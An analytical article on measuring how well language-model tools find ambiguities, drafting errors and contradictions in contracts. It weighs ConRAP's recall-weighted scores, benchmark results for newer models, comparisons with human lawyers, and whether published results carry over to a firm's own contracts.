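If nobody was going to check the contract at all, ConRAP would catch 508 ambiguities and raise 286 false alarms, which is worthwhile as long as a miss is more than about half as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is between about half as bad and 12 times as bad, using the filter is better than reading everything or reading nothing. A low-value contract with standard terms may well fall in that range, but in a long outsourcing contract with penalties for late delivery, a miss is probably worse than that.

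For a buyer comparing tools, the share of unflagged sentences that are ambiguous therefore matters more than the overall accuracy score. If a team thinks a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, the filter loses money once more than about one in 100 unflagged sentences is ambiguous. ConRAP left 206 sentences unflagged, so the limit would be about two, but 16 were ambiguous. Vendors seldom advertise this rate, but a team can estimate it by reading a random sample of the unflagged sentences.

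These sums assume that checking a flagged sentence takes as long as reading an unflagged one. That may not hold, and the result depends heavily on it. If the flag and its questions halve the time a reviewer needs, the 794 flagged sentences take as long as 397 would unaided, and the filter breaks even when a miss is as bad as about 75 false alarms, rather than about 12. But if the reviewer has to search the contract before dismissing each question, a flagged sentence could take longer than a plain one. If it takes about 26% longer, the 794 flagged sentences take as long as all 1,000 would without the tool, and the filter saves no time. Singhal and colleagues measured how long the model took, but not how long reviewers would take.

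### Measuring the right weight for recall

Daniel Berry, a requirements engineering researcher at the University of Waterloo, has argued for years that people who build tools like this should measure β rather than pick it out of habit. He is concerned with what he calls "hairy" tasks, such as searching for ambiguities, which people do easily on a page or two but can't manage on a large set of documents. A reviewer can reject a wrong suggestion by looking at that suggestion alone, whereas finding a real problem by hand means reading a lot of text that has no problem. A tool that finds nearly everything therefore saves a lot of work even if many of its suggestions are wrong.

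In *Evaluation of Tools for Hairy Requirements Engineering and Software Engineering Tasks*, Berry sets β to the time a person takes to find one real item by hand, divided by the time they take to reject one false alarm. For linking related documents in a software project, he cites an estimate of 15 minutes to find a link and assumes one minute to reject a bad one, which gives a β of 15. Data from SREE, an ambiguity finder, gave 8.7. For sorting app reviews, β ranged from about 1 for predicting ratings to 10 for finding bug reports. Few tool builders measure such a ratio. Berry quotes one team that chose F2 because it was "standard when recall needs to be weighted more than precision".

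Singhal and colleagues at least had contract penalties in mind, but they didn't derive the 2 from the size of those penalties either.

*Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?* (Berry, 2026), the newest version of the argument, offers a shortcut for teams without timings. If one sentence in ten is ambiguous, a person reads ten sentences on average to find one, so β should be about 10. In general, β is 1 divided by the base rate, the share of sentences that really are ambiguous. If checking a flag is faster than reading a sentence in place by some factor, β goes up by that factor.

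For the ConRAP test, the shortcut gives 1 ÷ 0.524, or 1.9. The conventional choice of 2 happens to be about right for these sentences, but it would be far too low for a contract where ambiguities are rare.

Berry also has a formula for how much a reviewer will have to read:

share of sentences flagged = base rate × recall ÷ precision

Berry argues that low precision is often tolerable. If 10% of a document's sentences are ambiguous, and a tool finds them all but is right only half the time, the reviewer has to read just 20% of the document. ConRAP was more precise than this hypothetical tool, but the reviewer would have to read 79% of its test set because so many of the sentences were ambiguous. Berry says his argument doesn't apply to tasks where the items sought are common, so it can't be used to defend ConRAP's false alarms on this test, although it may well hold for a contract with few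 ambiguities.

Using Berry's ratios directly as β gives misses too much weight, because the standard formula squares β. A measured ratio of 8.7 then makes one miss count as much as 76 false alarms, which is enough to reverse the conclusion about ConRAP in the calculations below.

| Score | False alarms that equal one miss | ConRAP | Flagging every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
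| F2 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| F3 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| F5 | 25 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| F8.7 | 76 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

ConRAP is still very slightly ahead at F3 but falls behind soon after. If β is not squared, so that at a ratio of 8.7 a miss counts as much as 8.7 false alarms, ConRAP is narrowly ahead, at 0.92 to 0.91. Berry now leans towards leaving β unsquared, because squaring gives recall too much weight. He notes that several published "F2" scores already use the unsquared formula, so two scores with the same name may not be comparable. ConRAP's score of 0.87 fits the squared formula, since the unsquared one would give about 0.83.

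Every score in the table, for both ConRAP and the trivial baseline, rises with β. A vendor can make any tool with high recall look better by choosing a larger β, which may be justified, so the score means little unless the baseline's score is reported with it.

A ratio of reading times also leaves out what happens after a miss. Berry mentions that some people want to adjust β for the harm of failing to find an item and for the nuisance of false alarms. For contracts that adjustment seems necessary, because the rework or dispute that follows a missed deadline clause matters much more than the time somebody would have spent finding it. It is probably simpler to estimate directly how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss, and compare that number with the break-even figure, than to adjust β.

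Some recent work in requirements engineering measures these things. Habib, Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues (2026), in *ReqSeek*, timed three annotators as they separated requirements from other text and calculated a β of 0.89, which puts slightly more weight on precision. That suited their purpose because a wrong entry would contaminate the dataset they were building, while a missed one would only make it smaller. But the annotators judged single sentences from a prepared sample of 102, so the timings probably leave out most of the searching that Berry has in mind. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) keeps F2 but also reports the share of all candidates that an analyst still has to review. For ConRAP that share would be 79%, and a reader who saw it next to the 0.87 would be much less likely to misunderstand the result.

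A team that wants its own numbers can collect them while it builds a test set. In his slides *Evaluation of Tools for Hairy RE Tasks*, which use an ambiguity finder as the example, Berry (2022) advises recording which ambiguities each expert finds alone and how long the checking takes. He warns that nobody can reconstruct these data later.

### What the questions were worth

The F2 score depends only on whether ConRAP flagged a sentence, so it doesn't measure the quality of the clarification questions. Singhal and colleagues therefore had delivery staff rate the 250 questions that ConRAP produced for a random sample of 100 sentences.

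The raters judged 70% of the questions useful. The published definition of "useful" is worded the wrong way round, but it appears to require that a question be grammatical, logical and relevant, and score more than 2 out of 4 for being specific. Almost all the questions were grammatical and logical, and only 3% repeated another question, but only 77% were relevant. The usual fault was a well-written question that didn't need asking, which a reviewer who knows the subject can dismiss quickly.

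The raters also judged whether the questions covered everything in the sentence that needed clarifying. The questions did so fully for 83% of sentences, partly for 16%, and hardly or not at all for 1%. The paper's conclusion reports this as 83% of ambiguities, but the raters scored sentences. If the sample resembled the full test set, nearly half of its sentences were clear, so the questions could not miss anything in them. In the worst case, all 17 incompletely covered sentences were among the 52 or so ambiguous ones, and the questions fully covered only about 67% of the ambiguous sentences.

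The third check, on the retrieved answers, found 383 out of 457 correct. If its 100 sentences were similar to these, the answering stage cut the number of questions by nearly half, from 457 to 250. The number of flagged sentences fell by only about a sixth, because one open question keeps a sentence flagged. This helps explain how ConRAP could shorten the list of questions considerably and still leave most of the contract to read.

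### A poor filter can still ask good questions

Some of the false alarms had some merit. Singhal and colleagues sorted the errors they found in about 500 questions. About 30% of the errors were about trivial points, such as which benefits count as "other employee benefits of any kind". Another 22% depended on a separate agreement, such as a merger agreement that defined the term "Closing". About 19% were questions like "Can you provide a copy of the then-current price list?", and 9% asked about words that the companies had blacked out before filing the contract publicly. The remaining 20% were incorrect answers.

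A delivery team might find some of these false alarms useful. An engineer who has never seen the merger agreement needs someone to find it, and whoever prices the upgrades will want the price list. The blacked-out words would not be a problem on a live contract, because the team would have the full text. The figure of 286 false alarms therefore probably overstates the wasted effort. We can't tell by how much, because the percentages are for questions rather than sentences.

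How the reviewer uses the output makes a larger difference. An analyst who reads carefully but notices only 85% of ambiguities, a figure Berry uses for an imaginary task, would find about 445 of the 524 by reading the whole contract without ConRAP. If the analyst reads only the sentences ConRAP flagged, the number falls to about 432, because ConRAP did not flag every ambiguous sentence. If the analyst reads the whole contract first and then goes through ConRAP's questions, the questions could point to most of the 79 ambiguities the analyst missed.

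In the best case only two or three would remain, but that would require the analyst to recognise every good question and ConRAP to do as well on the ambiguities people overlook as on the rest. Neither is likely. Even a much smaller gain, though, would be better than the loss from using the tool as a filter. Flagging every sentence has perfect recall and nearly the same F2 score, but it would not help this analyst because it doesn't suggest what to ask.

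A team that uses ConRAP this way should plan for extra reviewing hours, since the analyst reads the full contract and then has to dismiss about three questions in every ten. In return, an ambiguity the tool misses does no harm unless the analyst also missed it or read the sentence less carefully because it had no flag. Singhal and colleagues recommend a similar use, describing ConRAP as primarily a supplementary tool.

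## How well current models find problems in contracts

ConRAP's scores come from GPT-3.5, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with a current model. Since 2025, researchers and software companies have tested newer models on related tasks: finding a clause on a given subject, catching drafting errors, noticing conflicts between clauses, and listing the points a lawyer would raise. Checking for ambiguity requires all of these skills. The tests measure success differently, so their scores can't be compared, and most of the models already have successors.

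### Finding a clause on a named subject

A model has to find the right clause before it can decide whether a missing deadline appears elsewhere in the contract. *ContractEval* tested this with 19 models on 102 CUAD contracts. Each model read a whole contract and answered a question about each of 41 types of clause, such as whether the contract grants a licence. It had to answer by quoting the relevant sentences. About 30% of the 4,128 questions had an answer in the contract. For the rest, the right response was "no related clause".

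GPT-4.1 mini had the best F1 score, 0.644, and the larger GPT-4.1 scored almost the same. These scores are modest partly because a quotation counted as a miss if it left out any part of the passage the annotators had marked. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 mini quoted about 70% of the existing clauses in full. It wrongly reported only 7% of them as absent. Most of its misses were therefore incomplete or misplaced quotations, and a reader can still find the right page from an incomplete one.

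False alarms were more of a problem. For every three clauses that GPT-4.1 mini quoted in full, it quoted something for about two types of clause that the contract didn't contain. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly reported only 1.1% of the existing clauses as absent, but its precision was 0.38, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4.1 mini. The best F2 score in the test, 0.68, is no better than a program would get by returning the entire contract for every question.

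Firms can run small models on their own computers, which is attractive for confidential contracts, but these models did worse. One compressed version of Qwen3 8B wrongly reported 31% of the existing clauses as missing. Gemma 3 4B never made that mistake, but its F1 was only 0.19, presumably because it quoted something whether or not the contract had a relevant clause.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) give figures for newer ones in *Thomson*. They work for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, and their report promotes the company's own model. Averaged over several tests of contract understanding, Kimi K3 scored 77.2%, GPT-5.4 scored 74.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.4%. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, scored 73.2%, so the gap between small and large models may have narrowed. The tests cover privacy policies and insurance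 claims as well as commercial contracts. Many of the questions concern a single extract, so the average doesn't show how well these models search a long agreement.

### Ambiguities that researchers planted

Roy Choudhury and colleagues ran one of the few large tests that treat ambiguity as a separate category. They used language models to alter contracts from CUAD and another public collection, producing more than 7,500 flawed contracts. Ambiguity was one of five kinds of flaw, along with omissions, misused terms, broken structure and contradictions. Three specialists in language technology, none described as a lawyer, checked a quarter of the alterations and accepted nearly all of those.

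In the simplest version of the test, the model answered yes or no to whether a document contained any discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for about 92% of the CUAD contracts with a planted ambiguity. Its precision was about 49%, and only 48% of its answers were right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. These figures imply that it also answered yes for about 95% of the contracts without a planted flaw, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from its answer. Its scores for omissions and contradictions were nearly the same, as one would expect if the answer hardly depended on the text.

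Some of those false alarms may have been right, because the unaltered documents were real contracts and probably had ambiguities of their own. The question was also poorly chosen, since Singhal and colleagues had already found that a model does better when it has to list the unclear phrases. The models tested, which also included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, were mostly small and are now old. The result is a good reason to distrust a bare "yes, there is a problem", but it doesn't show that a current model would fail to list the unclear terms.

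Planted ambiguities may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of errors in financial documents, includes a tender clause that forbids the purchaser from imposing unreasonable conditions on the winning bidder. The flawed version adds "except in special circumstances". This makes the clause ambiguous, but it is a stock vague phrase at the end of a clear sentence, so anyone looking for vague phrases would notice it. The "lifetime of 20 years" clause in the wind farm contract contained no phrase that was so obviously vague.

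Disagreement among readers might be a better source of test cases, because it identifies ambiguities that have divided real people. In one of the tests that Chen and colleagues used, the model reads an insurance policy and a claim, then decides whether the policy covers the claim. Members of the public had already voted on each case, and where they disagreed strongly, the right answer is "it's ambiguous". The test has only 138 cases, all about insurance.

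### Defined terms, cross-references and other drafting errors

Before the parties sign a contract, a lawyer usually goes through it once more to remove leftover errors, which is called scrubbing. *ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. Nine lawyers with at least eight years in practice went through 44 contracts from the CUAD dataset, marked the errors already there, and inserted more. The report on the Thomson Reuters model, which several of the researchers also worked on, describes the data in detail.

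The result was 3,014 items in nine categories. About half are defined terms for the model to list. The rest are errors of eight types, including 689 capitalised terms that the contract never defines, 317 defined terms that appear without their capitals, 130 references to the wrong party, and wrong cross-references, such as "9.1" where the contract should refer to 10.1. The model reads the whole contract, looks for one category at a time, and has to give the location of everything it finds.

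Only one model reached an average recall of 0.75 across the categories, and Bang and colleagues call the results surprisingly poor. An earlier abstract, for a 2026 machine-learning conference, reported only one model above 0.60. The best score has gone up, though a change in the test could explain the difference.

Many of these errors matter to a delivery team. An undefined capitalised term, for example, leaves the team guessing what it covers. The errors should also be easier to find than most ambiguities, because the contract itself determines the right answer. The model needs no knowledge of the trade, and experts have little to disagree about. Yet the best model missed about a quarter of the items in an average category.

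In practice the shortfall may be smaller, because the test counts every repetition of an error separately. If a contract uses an undefined term 12 times and the model reports it twice, the score includes ten misses, although a reviewer could find the others with a text search. An ordinary program without a language model can also list every capitalised term that has no definition and every reference to a section that doesn't exist. It can't detect that a reference to an existing section, such as 9.1, should have been to 10.1, so a team would do well to use both the program and a language model.

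Newer models seem to be getting better at contract review. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude Legal Prompt Shock, LegalOn GPT 5.4 Review, Legal Innovators +* (2026) reports a test in which LegalOn, which sells contract software, compared two OpenAI models without any special set-up. GPT-5.2 was right 73.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.4%. GPT-5.4 made about a fifth fewer errors, with fewer misses and fewer false alarms. This is a vendor's test, and LegalOn gave the models 26 guidelines on what to check, so it shows progress on known issues more than on unexpected ambiguities.

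LegalOn also published *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026*, in which a language model read two reviews of the same provision, one from LegalOn's product and one from a general-purpose model, and chose the better one. This comparison is much less useful to a buyer because choosing the better review doesn't show how many problems either one missed.

### Contradictions between distant clauses

Two clauses that are each clear can still leave the reader unsure what to do if they contradict each other. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted 16 such contradictions in four long documents: a software licence and joint development agreement, a fund prospectus, and two technical specifications. In the licence agreement, one clause sends all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, while another gives a Tokyo court exclusive jurisdiction over disputes about termination.

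Fukui tested ten model set-ups on each document in two ways. When one model read the whole text, nine of the ten set-ups missed between 21% and 38% of the contradictions, and the tenth, Llama 3.3, missed nearly all of them. In the second test, five copies of the model each read different sections, with no information about the other copies, and their reviews were combined into one report. The same nine set-ups then missed between 74% and 100%. They missed more because a copy that read the arbitration clause, for example, could not detect a conflict with the clause about the Tokyo court if another copy had read that clause.

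Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning had the best result when the text was split, but it still missed 74% of the contradictions. Successive Anthropic models, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7, did not get steadily better at finding contradictions when they read the whole text.

Fukui also ran the split set-up on clean versions of the documents, which is necessary to count false alarms properly. The false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 9.4%, with the highest again from Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning. That rate counts four possible errors in each review; 6 of the model's 24 reviews of clean documents contained at least one false alarm. The models with no false alarms had also found almost none of the real contradictions, so their 0% rates are weak evidence of accuracy. Fukui reports no false alarm rates for models that read the whole text, which is how a careful team would use them.

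In the split test, the labels that told each copy which sections to read didn't match the documents, so Fukui corrected them for two documents and ran the test again with one model. That model found 70 of 80 contradictions when it read the whole text and 12 of 80 when the text was split. Some copies also spent their closing turns discussing an absent colleague called "Emma", which a commercial product would be unlikely to do. A second model scored only the first 8,000 characters of each report, so a contradiction first mentioned after that point would count as a miss. The drop may be larger or smaller in other tools, but any tool that never shows the two conflicting clauses to the same model at the same time should have the same difficulty.

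ConRAP starts from one sentence when it flags problems, so it could detect a contradiction between two clauses only if its answering step happened to retrieve both. Buyers should ask whether a product processes the whole contract at once, because the finished report may not show this.

Even a model that has the full text may overlook links between distant clauses. *ContraVis* (2026) tested models on four contracts of 15 to 55 pages, each with five planted contradictions. On the shorter contracts, a plain language model and a version with a map of related paragraphs both found three or four of the five. The plain model did worse on contradictions that depended on distant provisions. Four contracts are too few to establish the contract length at which this problem begins.

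The results also vary with the prompt and the model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) describes a search for contradictions in ten privacy policies, using several models and prompts. Each combination produced about 31 flags on average. None of the contradictions that the researchers confirmed turned up under every combination.

Users of commercial tools have also complained that a single review doesn't find everything. Customers of Spellbook, which sells contract software built on Anthropic's models, said they had to run a review three or four times, according to a customer story Anthropic published. Spellbook now tests models by running the same review of the same contract ten times and measuring how consistently the issues come up. The story is marketing, but the test is worth copying. A team can run a tool two or three times with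 different prompts and combine the flags, though this also produces more false alarms.

### Points that a specialist would raise

In the tests so far, the error was either already in the text or someone had added it. Shin (2026), in *XLaw-JP-27B*, tried a harder task with Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models in any of these studies. Shin works at Keio University and at X-Law, a company that offers its own legal model. The test uses twelve model contracts from the Japanese government, which cover deals such as joint research and licensing and come with an official commentary on the clauses.

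Each model acted as a startup's lawyer and, for each of 189 clauses, had to list the risks and negotiation points and suggest new wording. Opus 5.5 had first turned the commentary on each clause into a checklist, usually of three to six points, and then graded every answer against it. Opus 5.5's own answers covered 47.8% of the points, while the smaller open models covered between 17% and 27%.

One clause in a trademark licence is an example of what the weaker models missed. It requires the owner's consent for certain uses because, under Japanese law, anyone can apply to cancel a trademark's registration if a licensee misuses the mark. Shin's model produced a fluent list of general concerns, such as missing royalties and an unclear term, but left out the risk of cancellation, which Opus 5.5 included. The general concerns were reasonable, so a delivery team reading the weaker review would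 have no sign that anything was missing.

The score of 0.478 is hard to interpret because nobody gave the same clauses to lawyers who hadn't read the commentary, and who might also have missed some points. The score also doesn't count useful points that aren't in the commentary. On the other hand, Opus 5.5 wrote the checklist and graded its own answers, which may have raised its score, as Shin acknowledges.

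One of Shin's failed experiments suggests that a tool that does well on planted errors may do much worse on a real contract. Shin put 26 kinds of one-sided term, such as unlimited liability for one party or payment after more than 60 days, into sound clauses and trained the model on reviews of those clauses. Its score on the checklists barely moved, from 0.240 to 0.242, so the training didn't help it find the points that the government's drafting committee considered important.

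In the same study, Opus 5.5 wrote whole contracts from a list of agreed terms and scored 0.978 on checks of whether each term was present and consistent, although this test had only six contracts. Good drafting can give a misleading impression of how well a model finds problems, because writing down terms that someone has supplied is much easier than noticing which terms a clause needs.

Repairing a clause is a separate skill from finding problems in it. *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts* found that GPT-5 rewrote clauses far more than Claude Opus 4.1 or DeepSeek-v3.2-exp did, with about the same legal effect. Every unnecessary change is a risk for a delivery team because it may alter a term that both sides had understood. It is safer to ask the tool to write a question about a clause than to ask it for a new clause.

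### How many flags survive an expert's check

*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026), the newest study in this group, describes a system that uses public documents to write difficult professional questions, along with their answers and scoring rules. Reviewers then checked all three for faults. The study didn't use contracts, but reviewers did check whether the scoring rules would reject a reasonable alternative answer, which is close to asking whether a text has a second reasonable reading.

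Two reviewers with finance backgrounds checked 186 finance tasks. Between them, they flagged 15. One of the reviewers then checked the flags against the sources, and 12 held up, nine of them about the fairness of the scoring. Even on a small set, human experts had to withdraw one flag in five.

Two language models reviewed 50 tasks in each of four fields. In finance they found every problem the experts had found. In energy and medicine they flagged two to four tasks out of 50, and the researchers confirmed two of these flags in energy and none in medicine.

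The finance result is encouraging, but at the rate the experts found, a sample of 50 would contain only about three faulty tasks. The medicine result shows that when real problems are rare, even a tool that raises very few flags can be wrong every time. A well-drafted contract on standard terms may be more like those medical tasks than like the ConRAP test set, where half the sentences were ambiguous.

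### What lawyers miss

To judge whether a model that misses a quarter of the errors in a contract is unsafe, we need to know how many a lawyer would miss. There is little evidence on this, and much of it comes from companies that sell automated contract review.

Spellbook checked 60,000 pages of signed agreements that 520 organisations had filed with the US securities regulator, and published the results in *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors*. Canadian Lawyer's *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors* reports that the average number of issues per contract ranged from 0.18 at the best organisation to three at the worst. Spellbook attributes the errors more to long, disjointed documents than to careless lawyers.

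The general finding is believable, because the lawyers who built ContractScrub also found existing defects in contracts that companies had signed and filed. These errors had survived drafting, negotiation and a final check, usually by lawyers on both sides. However, the company has an obvious interest in a high number, and a drafting error can be as trivial as a missing capital letter.

Measuring how often human reviewers miss problems requires a different kind of study, in which people and models read the same contracts. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) took this approach with ten procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand. Senior lawyers set the correct answers, and junior lawyers, outsourced reviewers and models then reviewed the contracts. The human reviewers tended to report too few issues. The models tested are long out of date,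 but the results for human reviewers should be less outdated.

A later comparison tested drafting rather than review. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 30 drafting tasks to lawyers and 13 AI tools. The lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer did so 70% of the time and the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73.3%, a difference of one draft in 30.

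These findings mean that a lawyer's review is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, and that a team should compare a tool with what its own reviewers catch. They don't show that a model finds more ambiguities than an experienced analyst does.

### Which checks to give a model

The table gives the best available figure for each kind of check. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have all had successors since these tests, so their figures may be too low for current models.

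| Check | Share found | Models behind the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a clause on this subject? | 93–99% not wrongly reported absent; about 70% quoted in full by the best model | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | *ContractEval* |
| Defined terms, cross-references and similar errors | 75% in an average category, for the best model | Leading models of 2026 | Bang and colleagues |
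| Contradictions, with one model reading everything | 62–79% for nine of ten set-ups | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and others | Fukui |
| Contradictions, with the text split up | 0–26% for the same nine | The same | Fukui |
| Points in an expert commentary | 48% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Shin |

Models are best at finding a clause on a named subject. A team can rely on a large model to find the notice clause or the insurance clause, provided that someone reads the quoted passage and searches by hand when the model finds none. Models are also useful for checking defined terms and cross-references, because a person can confirm each flag in seconds and an ordinary program can catch some of what the model misses. Even together, the model and the program miss too many problems for the team to skip its own check.

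A model is worth using to look for contradictions if it reads the whole contract at once. Someone who knows the deal should still compare the parts that most often conflict, such as the liability cap and its exceptions, or the main agreement and its schedules. On specialist points, the best model covered less than half of the checklist, so the output is useful as a list of reminders for a lawyer or engineer but can't replace one.

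The table has no figures for vague wording, the most common reason for using such a tool. The test with planted ambiguities produced too many false alarms to give a meaningful share, and the other tests measured something else. ConRAP still provides the most detailed figures for unclear terms in real contracts.

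## Testing a tool on contracts it has not seen

ConRAP found 97% of the ambiguous sentences in its test set, but a firm can't assume that it would do as well on the firm's own contracts. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy on a wider range of legal documents is unverified. Claims about commercial products need the same caution. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites vendors that advertised that their legal research tools were free of hallucinations (false or invented answers) because the tools searched a trusted database. When researchers tested products from two large vendors, both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

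### What has to match

Reynolds argues that a result from one setting can support a claim about another only if five things match: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If any of these differs, the claim needs separate evidence that the difference is harmless. The table compares ConRAP's test with an imaginary outsourcing project.

| | ConRAP's test | The firm's project |
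|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-3.5 with ConRAP's prompts and retrieval | A vendor's product built on a newer model |
| Population | Sentences from 25 types of English-language contract in US public filings | A draft agreement under English law, with a statement of work |
| Conditions | One contract file, sometimes with words blacked out | The full text, possibly with schedules and related agreements |
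| Outcome | Any ambiguity, however trivial | Ambiguities that would hold up the work |
| Period | The model as it was before publication in 2024 | The life of the project |

All five differ, and some of the differences should help the firm while others should hurt it, so the tool could score lower on the firm's contracts than it did in the published test.

### Contract type, law and language

Models do much better on some types of contract than on others. When Arbel and Hoffman hid one term in each of 119 recent contracts, six models recovered 98% of the hidden terms in promissory notes but only 61% in indemnification provisions. They recovered about 94% of the terms that followed the usual market or legal rule, and 60% of those that departed from it. All six models failed on the same five contracts, where the hidden term reversed the usual rule. One licence, for example, let the licensee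 sublicense to anyone without the licensor's consent.

Guessing a hidden term is a different task from flagging an unclear one, and a model sorted the terms into usual and unusual. But the same tendency to assume usual terms could lead a tool to mistake an odd clause for the standard one and fail to flag it. Adding a second model may not help much, since the models tended to make the same mistakes.

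Models' rankings can also change with the type of document. Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026), in *Breaking Bureaucracy*, tested ten open models that an organisation can run on its own computers. Gemma-4 26B came first at judging whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a given statement, with 81.2% of its answers right. It came ninth on similar questions about wills from Idaho, and ninth again on wills from Tennessee. The two sets of wills had only 154 and 255 questions, and wills are very different from commercial contracts. Still, a buyer who chose the winner of the contract test to check these wills would have chosen badly.

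There is less evidence on differences in law and language. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* notes that drafting conventions and the threshold for enforcing a term vary even among common-law systems. It also warns against applying its results to specialised contracts, such as those for energy or defence procurement. Shin's models did poorly on Japanese contracts, but the study had no matching test in English, so it is unclear whether the language was the reason.

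Public test sets also tend to leave out the documents that delivery teams use most. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), a study of how well models extract contract data, lists amendments, statements of work, order forms and schedules among the documents that should be added to its test set. The ConRAP researchers removed headings and bullets before they extracted sentences. In a statement of work, a bullet may make sense only under its heading, so a tool that handles full sentences well could do badly on such bullets.

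### Contracts the model may have met in training

CUAD consists of public filings, so a model may have read the test contracts during training. It may also have seen the test questions and answers. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people quickly copy new test sets into code repositories, forums and other datasets, which makes it hard to keep them out of later training.

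In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of tax-law questions, Gemini 3 Pro had a contamination score of about 90% and answered 95% of one set of questions correctly. GPT-4.1 had a contamination score of about 30% and answered 86% correctly. Prior exposure may explain only part of this difference, because Gemini 3 Pro is also a newer and stronger model. Models can also do well without prior exposure. In Arbel and Hoffman's study, the two models with known training dates recovered 91% and 88% of the hidden terms in contracts filed after their training ended.

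GPT-3.5 can hardly have memorised the answers to ConRAP's test, because the researchers created the labels for the study. They have since published those labels, and a newer model may have trained on them, so a high score on the same 1,000 sentences would be harder to trust. Testing on a firm's confidential contracts avoids this problem, provided that the model's supplier doesn't train on them.

### What ConRAP's errors depended on

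Singhal and colleagues' breakdown of ConRAP's errors gives some idea of what would change on a live contract. The predictions in the right-hand column are inferences from the causes of those errors.

| Cause of the error | Share of errors | Likely change on a live contract |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial question | 29.9% | Little change unless the team can tell the tool which details it needs |
| Term that depends on another agreement | 21.8% | Fewer errors if the tool receives that agreement |
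| Wrong answer | 20.0% | Fewer with a better model, but perhaps more in a long contract with many similar clauses |
| Reference to an outside price list | 19.4% | Fewer if the tool receives the list |
| Redacted text | 8.9% | None if the team has the full text |

About half of the errors therefore came from text that wasn't in the file. A team can probably prevent many of them by collecting the related agreements, price lists and schedules before it runs the tool. Conversely, the tool will produce many needless questions if it is given only an order form that takes most of its terms from a master agreement.

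In a draft contract, a blank marked "to be agreed" looks much like a redaction, but it is a real gap, so the tool should flag it.

Removing half the errors might not halve the number of clear sentences that ConRAP flags, because a sentence stays flagged as long as any question about it is open.

### When fewer sentences are ambiguous

ConRAP's precision would fall on a better-drafted contract even if it handled clear and ambiguous sentences as well as it did in the test. Suppose 100 sentences in a 1,000-sentence contract are ambiguous, compared with 524 in the test set. With a recall of 97%, ConRAP catches 97 of them. If it flags 60% of the 900 clear sentences, as it did in the test, it raises about 540 false alarms. Its precision is then 97 ÷ (97 + 540), or about 15%.

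| Ambiguous sentences per 1,000 | Right flags | False alarms | Precision | F2 score | Share of unflagged sentences that are ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 524 (the test set) | 508 | 286 | 64% | 0.88 | 7.8% |
| 300 | 291 | 421 | 41% | 0.76 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 97 | 541 | 15% | 0.47 | 0.8% |

The F2 score nearly halves, although the tool hasn't changed. When a buyer compares two products by scores from different test sets, the difference may therefore come from the test sets rather than the products.

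With the figures in the bottom row, a reviewer who skips the unflagged sentences would miss one ambiguity for every 120 clear sentences skipped, compared with one for every 12 in the test set. So ConRAP would be a safer filter on this contract than on its own test set, but the reviewer would still have to read 64% of the sentences and dismiss most of the flags. Even if supplying the missing documents halved the false alarms, precision would rise only to about 26%.

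Recall and the false-alarm rate probably wouldn't stay constant in practice. Plainer drafting might produce fewer false alarms, but the ambiguities that remain may be harder to find, which would lower recall. The share of ambiguous sentences also depends on what the firm counts as ambiguous. A team that ignores harmless phrases like "businesslike manner" will find fewer ambiguities in the same contract than ConRAP's labellers would, and this alone will lower the tool's precision.

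### A model that changes after the test

The supplier can change the model after the firm has tested it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how suppliers update a model, its safety policies or the servers it runs on without changing the endpoint, the address other programs use to reach the model. A contract tool built on that model may then behave differently, even though neither the firm nor the tool's vendor has changed anything.

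Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often the models behind APIs change in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent short requests to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible first words. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, which belonged to seven of the ten suppliers. The method can detect a change of hardware, so some of these changes may not have affected contract review, but users would have had to run their own test to find out.

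The vendor's settings can matter as much as the model. Baratov and colleagues tested Qwen-3.5 27B on the same contract questions with different settings. With a fixed answer format and reasoning mode off, it was right about 80% of the time. With reasoning on and no fixed format, it was right only 26% of the time, mainly because 69% of its answers contained no usable verdict. A firm should therefore treat a new prompt or output format as a new version of the tool.

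### A trial on the firm's own contracts

A firm can avoid most of this guesswork by running a local trial. Reynolds points out that such a trial replaces the published score rather than confirming it, because the firm can decide without knowing how well that score applies to its own contracts. The results apply only to the types of contract and the version of the tool that the firm tested. A trial for contract ambiguity could go as follows.

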